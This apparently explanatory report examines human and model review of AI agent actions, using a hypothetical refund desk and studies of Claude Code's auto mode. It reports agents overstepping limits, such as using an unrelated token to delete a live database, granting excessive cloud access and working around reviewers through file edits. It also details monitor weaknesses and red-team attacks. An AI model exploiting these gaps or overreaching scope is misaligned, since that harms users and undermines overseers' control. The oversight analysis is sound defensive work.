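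These limits won't help in the week after Christmas, when 300 honest customers a day may ask for more than 200 euros. Reviewing their requests would take 15 hours, and a reviewer who had to finish in 5 hours would have only one minute for each. The retailer should instead set a maximum number of reviews per shift, let the remaining requests wait, and have the agent tell those customers when to expect an answer.

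## How often human reviewers catch a bad action

The break-even point for the 200-euro limit depended on a guess that reviewers stop three quarters of the wrong payments they see. In tests of people supervising AI agents, catch rates have ranged from 14% to 76%, and the largest test had the lowest rate.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how people approve the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs a command. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though clicking "approve" never ran anything dangerous.

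Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start, and Anthropic gives no group sizes for this comparison.

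If the retailer's reviewers did this badly, only payments above about 1,100 euros would be worth the cost of reviewing. Several differences suggest they would do better. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Each faced only one dangerous prompt, and judging a computer command takes different knowledge from judging a complaint about a coffee machine. Reviewing is also the refund reviewer's job, while a programmer sees each prompt as an interruption. But deadlines in real work could make people less careful than the testers were.

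Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because the article argues for replacing most of these prompts with the company's own automated reviewer. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely. He wants more independent confirmation of how well the automated reviewer resists attacks. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if people review more carefully when they know the stakes are high, which the experiment didn't test.

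### Approvals in everyday use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely. However, they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

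Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with them off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 agent users, only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do.

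Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy tracked how supervision changes with experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

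One reading is that people get tired of checking and stop. Anthropic prefers another, that experienced users now watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. The interruptions show that these users are still paying some attention. But people who approve every action beforehand have little need to interrupt, so turning approvals off would by itself raise the interruption rate somewhat. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither reason has much to do with stopping harm. Each reading is probably true of some users, and the study can't show which group catches more bad actions because it has no count of the ones that got through.

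The same study examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer had further checks in its own systems. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), probably because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

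These averages are reassuring about agents in general, but the retailer can learn little from them. Two of the three tool calls in the coffee-machine run, the payment and the email, are hard or impossible to undo. A person can also be "involved" in a tool call without being able to spot a mistake in it.

### Other experiments with agents

Three experiments from 2026 measured how well people supervise agents on other kinds of work.

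*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or deny every action.

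In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't detect. One program was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should have been zero.

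In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. Four groups of 20 reviewed the same kinds of request, but each group's screen showed different information, ranging from a short description of the action to a full account of the steps that led to it.

| Experiment | Share of cases that were bad | Catch rate |
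| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 with obvious faults | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The catch rates aren't directly comparable, because a bad action meant something different in each experiment. Some of Yan's participants may have approved $12 of travel insurance because they thought it was a good idea, while nobody would want the command in Anthropic's test. Still, the lowest rate comes from the only experiment in which bad actions were rare. If 1 in 100 large refunds is wrong, the refund desk is much closer to Anthropic's test in this respect than to the others.

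*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most experiments on overseeing AI for using artificial checking tasks. The retailer can use these experiments to learn what makes reviewers miss things, but it has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate.

### Why reviewers miss things

People overlook rare things more often than common ones, even when they are searching for them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. In the paper's own experiments, students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a target counted as rare when it appeared in 10% of displays. Wrong refunds, at 1 in 100, are ten times rarer.

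Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

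A refund reviewer is in a similar position, because the agent has already proposed an answer and has usually been right before. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check independently. Explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes following a bad recommendation from failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. A refund reviewer would make the second mistake by approving a suspicious claim because the monitor hadn't flagged it.

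Time pressure makes both habits worse. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Programmers who found the hidden fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Part of that gap is the time spent fixing the fault, so it doesn't prove that more time would have helped the others.

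Even a reviewer with plenty of time needs facts that don't come from the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to put a pizza in an online shopping basket. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log then listed three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. Checking the basket would have revealed the discrepancy.

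Hossain and colleagues measured how often people approved unsafe agent requests when shown different information. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse. Across all the scenarios, people who saw a short description approved 55% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and also adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. With a screen that connected the relevant steps, people approved 24%, though this last improvement could be chance.

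The extra information slowed reviewers down, from 16 seconds for a typical decision on the simplest screen to 33 on the fullest, and they refused more harmless requests, 14% instead of 8%. The overworked reviewer in the earlier example, who has 36 seconds per refund, would have just enough time for a typical decision but not for a difficult one.

People who miss a bad action usually don't know it. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers failed to fix the hidden fault in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had checked something beyond the required tests, but often they had only rerun the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. The retailer therefore can't find out how well its reviewers catch bad actions by asking them.

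### What may raise the catch rate

The most popular proposal is to ask reviewers for fewer, larger decisions, and the best argument for it is the 39% rejection rate for plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans also give the reviewer more information than the usual prompt, a single line containing a raw command. The improvement may come from better information rather than fewer approvals.

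Yan's experiment suggests that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. In a second group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions out of 18 and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These users blocked 54% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed everything, a difference that chance could easily explain. A session of 18 actions is probably too short for fatigue to matter, so fewer prompts might help more over a full day.

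A third group could set standing rules, such as "never delete anything", but chose "ask me" for 81% of its rules. The group blocked only 40% of the bad actions, and people rather than rules approved most of the others. Yan added later recruits to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. In a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue, Kodathala and colleagues similarly found that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered.

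When the retailer combines requests into one larger decision, it should show related ones on the same screen, such as several claims from the same address. Approving 20 unrelated refunds with one button would save time, but reviewers would be more likely to miss a bad one.

The evidence for rotating reviewers is indirect. Anthropic's catch rate fell as sessions grew longer, and Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that alertness fades quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is suggestive at best. Neither experiment tested whether a fresh reviewer would do better.

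The retailer could still easily try rotation. Three people could share the five hours of daily reviews, so that each handles about 33 requests and spends the rest of the day on other work. This may not help much, because even the testers who encountered the dangerous command early in a session missed it about five times in six.

Requiring a reason for each approval has even less direct evidence behind it. The closest study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), tested whether 303 people would notice that an attacker had taken over their agent. Fewer than one in ten did when the only warning was a notice at the start, compared with about one in four when an alert interrupted their work and made them acknowledge it. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for these groups, and the alert also told people where to look, which a required reason wouldn't.

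Slowing people down doesn't seem to be enough either, since Becker and colleagues cite a study in which a forced delay did not stop people from missing rare targets. If the retailer does require a reason, the reviewer should have to name a fact from the original records, such as "delivered 34 days ago, no photograph". If "looks fine" is accepted, reviewers will soon write nothing else. At 20 seconds each, writing the reasons would add about half an hour to a day of 100 reviews.

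The evidence for planted test cases is better than for the other three, though it comes from visual searches. Becker and colleagues added displays that always contained a target, and afterwards they told participants where it was. In one experiment, this raised detection of the rare targets in the ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant change in false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, and it didn't extend to other kinds of target. When people searched for both T and O but the planted displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other.

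Telling reviewers what they missed may help too. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. They had also had more practice by then, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

Airports have used planted cases for years. Their X-ray machines add pictures of guns and bombs to the images of passengers' bags, and the officer learns immediately whether an alarm was for a planted picture. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at a European airport caught 88% of these pictures. That is far higher than any of the rates for people supervising agents, but the officers are trained specialists, and some planted pictures are easy to recognise as fakes. Officers judged that 34% contained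 a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

### Measuring a team's catch rate

The retailer can build planted cases from refunds that staff have already confirmed were bad, changing the names, dates and products. The cases should cover different problems, such as an invented fault, a second claim on the same order and a request for a relative's data. If every planted case is an invented fault, the result won't show how well reviewers spot the other problems.

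The approval software then adds two planted cases a day to the 100 real requests, at random times. Reviewers know that the retailer does this but can't tell which cases are planted. The payment system can identify them, and it pays nothing if a reviewer approves one. The software shows the reviewer the answer straight after the decision. The two extra reviews take six minutes and cost about 3 euros a day.

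Suppose the team catches 12 of the first 20. Its measured catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate (0.6), n is the number of cases (20), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is:

(0.696 ± 0.235) ÷ 1.192 = 39% to 78%

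The retailer can use this range to check the approval limit. With the earlier figures of 1.50 euros per review and 1 wrong payment in 100, a review saves more than it costs when the refund exceeds 150 euros divided by the catch rate.

| Planted cases caught | Days needed | Plausible catch rate | Refund above which review is worth its cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 of 20 | 10 | 39% to 78% | Between 190 and 390 euros |
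| 60 of 100 | 50 | 50% to 69% | Between 220 and 300 euros |
| 240 of 400 | 200 | 55% to 65% | Between 230 and 270 euros |

After ten days, the retailer can't tell whether its 200-euro limit makes sense. After 50 days, it has good evidence that a slightly higher limit would save money, although it may want to keep reviewing smaller refusals for the customers' sake.

The calculation assumes that planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones. If reviewers learn to recognise the planted cases, the measured rate will be too high. A senior adviser should therefore also recheck a random sample of approved real refunds. With only one wrong request a day, rechecking is too slow to measure the catch rate, but it can find kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant.

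The retailer also has to measure the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted case. The senior adviser can reread the real requests that reviewers rejected and count how many were sound. If reviewers reject 14% of sound requests, the rate for the fullest screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, about 14 honest customers a day will have to wait or argue.

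Twenty cases are far too few to judge individual reviewers. If five reviewers share them, each gets four, and someone who catches 75% in the long run will miss at least two of the four 26% of the time. European rules require retraining for airport officers who fall below a minimum hit rate, but the retailer would need months of results before it could fairly do the same.

The retailer should set a minimum catch rate for the whole team before it sees any results. If the minimum is 75%, catching 12 of 20 bad actions doesn't prove that the team falls short, because the range for its true rate extends to 78%. Catching 60 of 100 does prove it, and the head of customer service would then have to change how reviews work or lower the sums that the agent may pay.

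## Letting a model review actions in place of a person

If a team of human reviewers misses its minimum catch rate, the retailer could give some of the work to a model reviewer, an AI classifier that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic launched it as a trial in March 2026 and, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a middle path between approving every action and skipping approval altogether. It is now the default for new terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI added a similar feature to its coding agent, Codex, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent takes over the user's approvals when Codex wants to act outside its sandbox, the closed-off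 area where it normally works.

### How auto mode decides

Most of Claude Code's actions, such as reading files and editing project files, don't go to the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading a file can't change anything, and that programmers can inspect and reverse project edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies. Skipping the review of these actions saves time and cost. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and requests to websites.

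The reviewer works in two stages. First, a fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. An action that passes the filter runs, while a flagged action goes back to the reviewer with the same input and instructions to reason carefully before deciding. Reasoning is slow and expensive, so Anthropic uses it only for the minority of actions that the filter flags.

In both stages, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's other text or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a mistake, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removed the tool results because they can contain instructions that attackers have planted in web pages and files. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

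When Anthropic put the explanations and results back, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. A reviewer that received only the tool calls missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

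When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to just one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user approves actions again. This limit matters because the reviewer may miss a bad action on any retry. If a reviewer misses 17% of bad actions and its verdicts are independent, an agent that proposes the same bad action three times has a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting it approved. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, which should make such repeated attempts rare.

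An unattended agent has nobody to return control to. In March, auto mode ended an unattended run that reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. The refund agent runs unattended and handles only one payment per run, so the retailer should send a payment to staff the first time the reviewer blocks it.

### What the second stage gains and loses

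In March, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses a bad action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Misses a bad action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can lift a block but never add one. This can reduce false alarms, but it can also let through harmful actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic accepted more misses because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones. If the retailer used such a reviewer on 2,000 harmless emails a day, the first stage alone would block 170 of them, and the two stages together would block 8.

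The 17% figure is rough because it represents about 9 of 52 actions, and the Wilson formula gives a plausible range of 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but read too much into something the user had said. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to fix this, but every change it found did more harm than good.

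### Fewer harmful sessions, without random assignment

In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers, while the testers had refused 13.6%. Anthropic also compared auto mode with human review in real use. From May to June, it collected Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

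At severity 7 or above, 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of the manually approved ones. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level.

But these users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People may switch to manual approval because they are about to do something dangerous, and their sessions would then contain more harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, since people tend to use it for long tasks, in which more can go wrong.

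The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, which could hide a higher overall rate of serious harm in auto mode. Suppose the safety system flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts trigger flags. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would have the higher overall rate whenever its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

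Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack the system. Apollo Research, a safety company, designed attacks to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in content that the agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models even with the reviewer switched off, so most of this result is due to the models rather than the reviewer. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%.

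### Why 81% got through in a stress test

The first independent test of auto mode had a much worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 everyday system administration requests, such as cancelling "my stale job for ticket 4812". Many were deliberately vague. Each request came with a fixed list of the items the agent was allowed to touch, and other people's jobs and files with similar names sat beside them.

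The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the list. Auto mode let 115 of those through, or 81%.

| Route | Overreaching actions let through | Permitted actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File edits that skip the reviewer | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| Actions that the reviewer checked | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

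Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from actions that skip review. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, which had the same effect. Auto mode let the edit through because it treats changes to project files as routine. Version control is a good safeguard for source code, but it comes too late when a file controls a live system. The retailer would have the same problem if the agent could mark an order as refunded by editing the order database, because an approval rule on the payment tool wouldn't apply.

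The choice of tasks explains much of the remaining gap between the two miss rates. Anthropic's 52 actions came from its employees' everyday work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately tested the boundary between permitted and forbidden targets. They say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. A model graded the actions, and a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with 44 of its labels, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap. A company whose staff give agents vague instructions about shared systems should expect a miss rate closer to the one in Ji and colleagues' stress test than to Anthropic's.

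### Rules that nobody wrote down

Newer models still let through many overreaching actions. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks with three coding agents. Claude Code's reviewer let through 13 of the 24 overreaching actions it checked (54%), Codex's let through 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's let through 28 of 35 (80%). Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the overreaching actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

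The reviewers had little information to judge by, since 132 of the 143 overreaching actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' results. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. A programmer approving that deletion might well notice a colleague's name. Anthropic's tester study couldn't measure this advantage of human approval because the testers weren't working on their own projects.

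Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that named the permitted owner, environment and project. They ran the same actions past the reviewers again:

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
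| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's reviewer checked the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Because its verdicts vary, the starting miss rate used here is 67%, the highest of the three, rather than 54%.

Using a stronger model as the reviewer helped much less than stating the limits. Misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

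Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an overreaching action in 384 runs. The researchers took these limits from the answer key, which made them complete and correct. A manager writing limits from memory would probably forget some. Even so, a retailer choosing between writing clearer limits and buying a better reviewer should write the limits first.

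Clear limits only help if the reviewer enforces them. Codex's reviewer separately rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them, usually because the harm looked small or reversible. At the refund desk, the reviewer should reject a payment that nobody authorised, even if it is for 5 euros.

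### Commands with hidden effects

A reviewer that reads only the text of a command can also miss what the command will do. Willison gives the example of a malicious software package whose instructions include running a second package before testing. The command looks like ordinary preparation, but the second package sends the user's data to an attacker. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop this, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

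*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a command before reviewing it. The paper's system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there without network access, and gives a model reviewer a short report of the files it changed and the connections it attempted. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot. On a set of 682 programming tasks, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems. One of the six was auto mode, though with an OpenAI model as its reviewer.

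This method works only for effects that software can reverse. Caper couldn't try out a refund, because restoring the snapshot wouldn't recover the 240 euros sent to the customer. But the retailer has less need to try out a refund, since the payment request already states the amount and the card.

### What a person adds after the model

If a person also reviews everything that the model allows, the combination should catch more than either alone. The counts from Anthropic's tester study show how much more:

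| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The model missed 116 commands, and people caught 6 of those. Adding a person raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If people's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, people would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that the model missed, or about 16. They refused only six, so those commands were apparently also harder for people to spot. Two reviewers who tend to miss the same things catch less together than you would expect from their separate catch rates.

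Refund reviewers should do better than these testers. Suppose they catch 60% of wrong payments, as in the example with planted cases, while a review still costs 1.50 euros and 1 large payment in 100 is wrong. If a model reviewer has already removed some of the wrong payments, each human review has less left to find:

| Share of wrong payments the model misses | Wrong payments left per 10,000 | Refund above which a human review is worth its cost |
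| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (no model reviewer) | 100 | 250 euros |
| 81% (Ji and colleagues) | 81 | 310 euros |
| 54% (Yang and colleagues, Claude Code) | 54 | 460 euros |
| 17% (Anthropic, real overreach) | 17 | 1,470 euros |
| 11% (Anthropic, tester study) | 11 | 2,270 euros |

The last column is 1.50 euros divided by 60% of the share of wrong payments that remain. The limits in the bottom rows are probably too low, because people overlook rare errors more often and the model leaves them the harder cases. None of these miss rates was measured on refunds, so the retailer should also send its planted cases through the model reviewer before it raises the limit for human approval.

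### Which approvals to hand over

The main argument for replacing routine approvals is that people do them badly. Users who tire of permission prompts switch them off, and then nobody reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were drifting towards bypassing the checks entirely. In the tester study, people's catch rate also fell as sessions went on, while auto mode's stayed level.

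Model reviewers have also stopped serious mistakes in real work. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. A tired person could easily have approved it, since Claude had been asked to set up access.

Anthropic supports human review of high-stakes actions and advises users to check risky changes to live systems themselves. It wrote in March that auto mode is a large improvement for people who skip approvals but "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

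This advice makes sense even if the model catches more bad actions than the average person. An 11% miss rate is tolerable for 30-euro refunds but not for deleting a customer database. A model's mistakes are also easier to exploit. An attacker's message that gets past one tired employee may fail with the next, but a message that gets past a model reviewer will probably keep working until somebody changes the reviewer.

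The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they compare the model with different people. Anthropic's evidence is about programmers who click through dozens of prompts while trying to do something else. Little of it applies to a refund reviewer who has three minutes per case, a screen built from the original records and regular planted tests. Nobody has published a comparison between that kind of reviewer and a model.

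For the retailer, the best place to start is the 1,900 smaller requests a day, which nobody reviews beforehand. If 19 of those decisions are wrong, a model reviewer that misses half of them still stops nine or ten. Its false alarm rate decides whether this is practical:

| False alarm rate | Sound decisions blocked a day | Staff time at three minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% (Anthropic's everyday traffic) | 8 | 24 minutes |
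| 2% (Claude Code with limits stated) | 38 | 2 hours |
| 37% (Claude Code with vague requests) | 696 | 35 hours |

The retailer should keep human approval for refunds above 200 euros at first. The model reviewer can also judge these refunds, with its verdicts hidden from the human reviewer. The retailer can then compare the two on planted cases for a few months before deciding whether to raise the limit.

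Fixed rules, not the model, should decide which actions go to a person. In Claude Code, Anthropic lets users list commands that always require a person's approval, and the software checks this list before it consults the reviewer. But the list matches the text of a command, so a rule for commands that begin with "git push", which publishes code, misses the same command with an extra option between "git" and "push". Telling the agent "don't push" is even less reliable, because auto mode can lose that instruction when it shortens a long conversation. The retailer can avoid both problems by having the payment system hold every refund above the limit, however the agent words its request.

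### Who answers when no person approved

If the model reviewer lets a bad refund through, the record won't show an employee's approval. The agent's authority still comes from the head of customer service, who signed its delegation token. OpenAI's documentation describes automatic review in Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the agent gains no new permissions. The head of customer service is therefore still accountable for the refund. She can explain why she let a model review refunds, which rules she gave it and how often she tested it.

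This could be fairer than the old arrangement, because an approver with 36 seconds per case would no longer take the blame. But managers may treat the model's decision as final, much as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. The retailer should add "let a model approve actions" to its register of decision types, with a named owner and a review date. For a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, the retailer would also still need human overseers, because Article 26 requires people to fill that role.

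The reviewer's settings can also make it unclear who is responsible for an action. In Claude Code, administrators can set rules for a whole company, but Anthropic warns that an exception added by a single developer can override some of them. If an action gets through because of such an exception, the developer who added it has to explain why. The retailer should record who makes each change to the rules, and block anything that must never happen either in the payment system or with rules that no developer can override.

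An automatic approval will leave a less detailed record than a human one. The fast filter gives no reasons, so for most approved actions an investigator would find only the input and the verdict. Rerunning the reviewer on the same input may not help much, given how often Claude Code's reviewer changed its verdict on the same 24 actions. The retailer should store exactly what the reviewer received, its verdict, its rules and its model version. That version can change without the retailer doing anything. Anthropic's default reviewer, for example, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5. After such a switch, the retailer should treat the model as a new reviewer and test it with planted cases before it approves any real payments.

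## Two failures examined control by control

Two real incidents from 2026 are a better guide than the hypothetical refund desk to whether the four controls matter in practice. In April, a coding agent deleted a small company's live database. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some customers can't operate without the software. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a hosting company.

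| When | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 24 April, afternoon | The agent is working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when a credential doesn't match |
| Soon afterwards | It searches local files and finds a Railway token in one that has nothing to do with its task. It uses the token to delete a storage volume, and the live database and backups disappear in nine seconds |
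| Later | Crane asks the agent to explain itself, and it lists the safety rules it broke |
| 25 April | Crane publishes his account on X |
| After the post | Railway recovers the data and adds a delay before deletions take effect |

The customers were harmed less than the first reports suggested. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour of joining the online discussion. Getting the business running again took 30 hours. The same article says a full reconstruction will take weeks, but that estimate may date from before the recovery.

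Four separate faults contributed to the loss. The last column is inference, since nobody can rerun that afternoon.

| Fault | Who could have corrected it | If only this had been different |
| --- | --- | --- |
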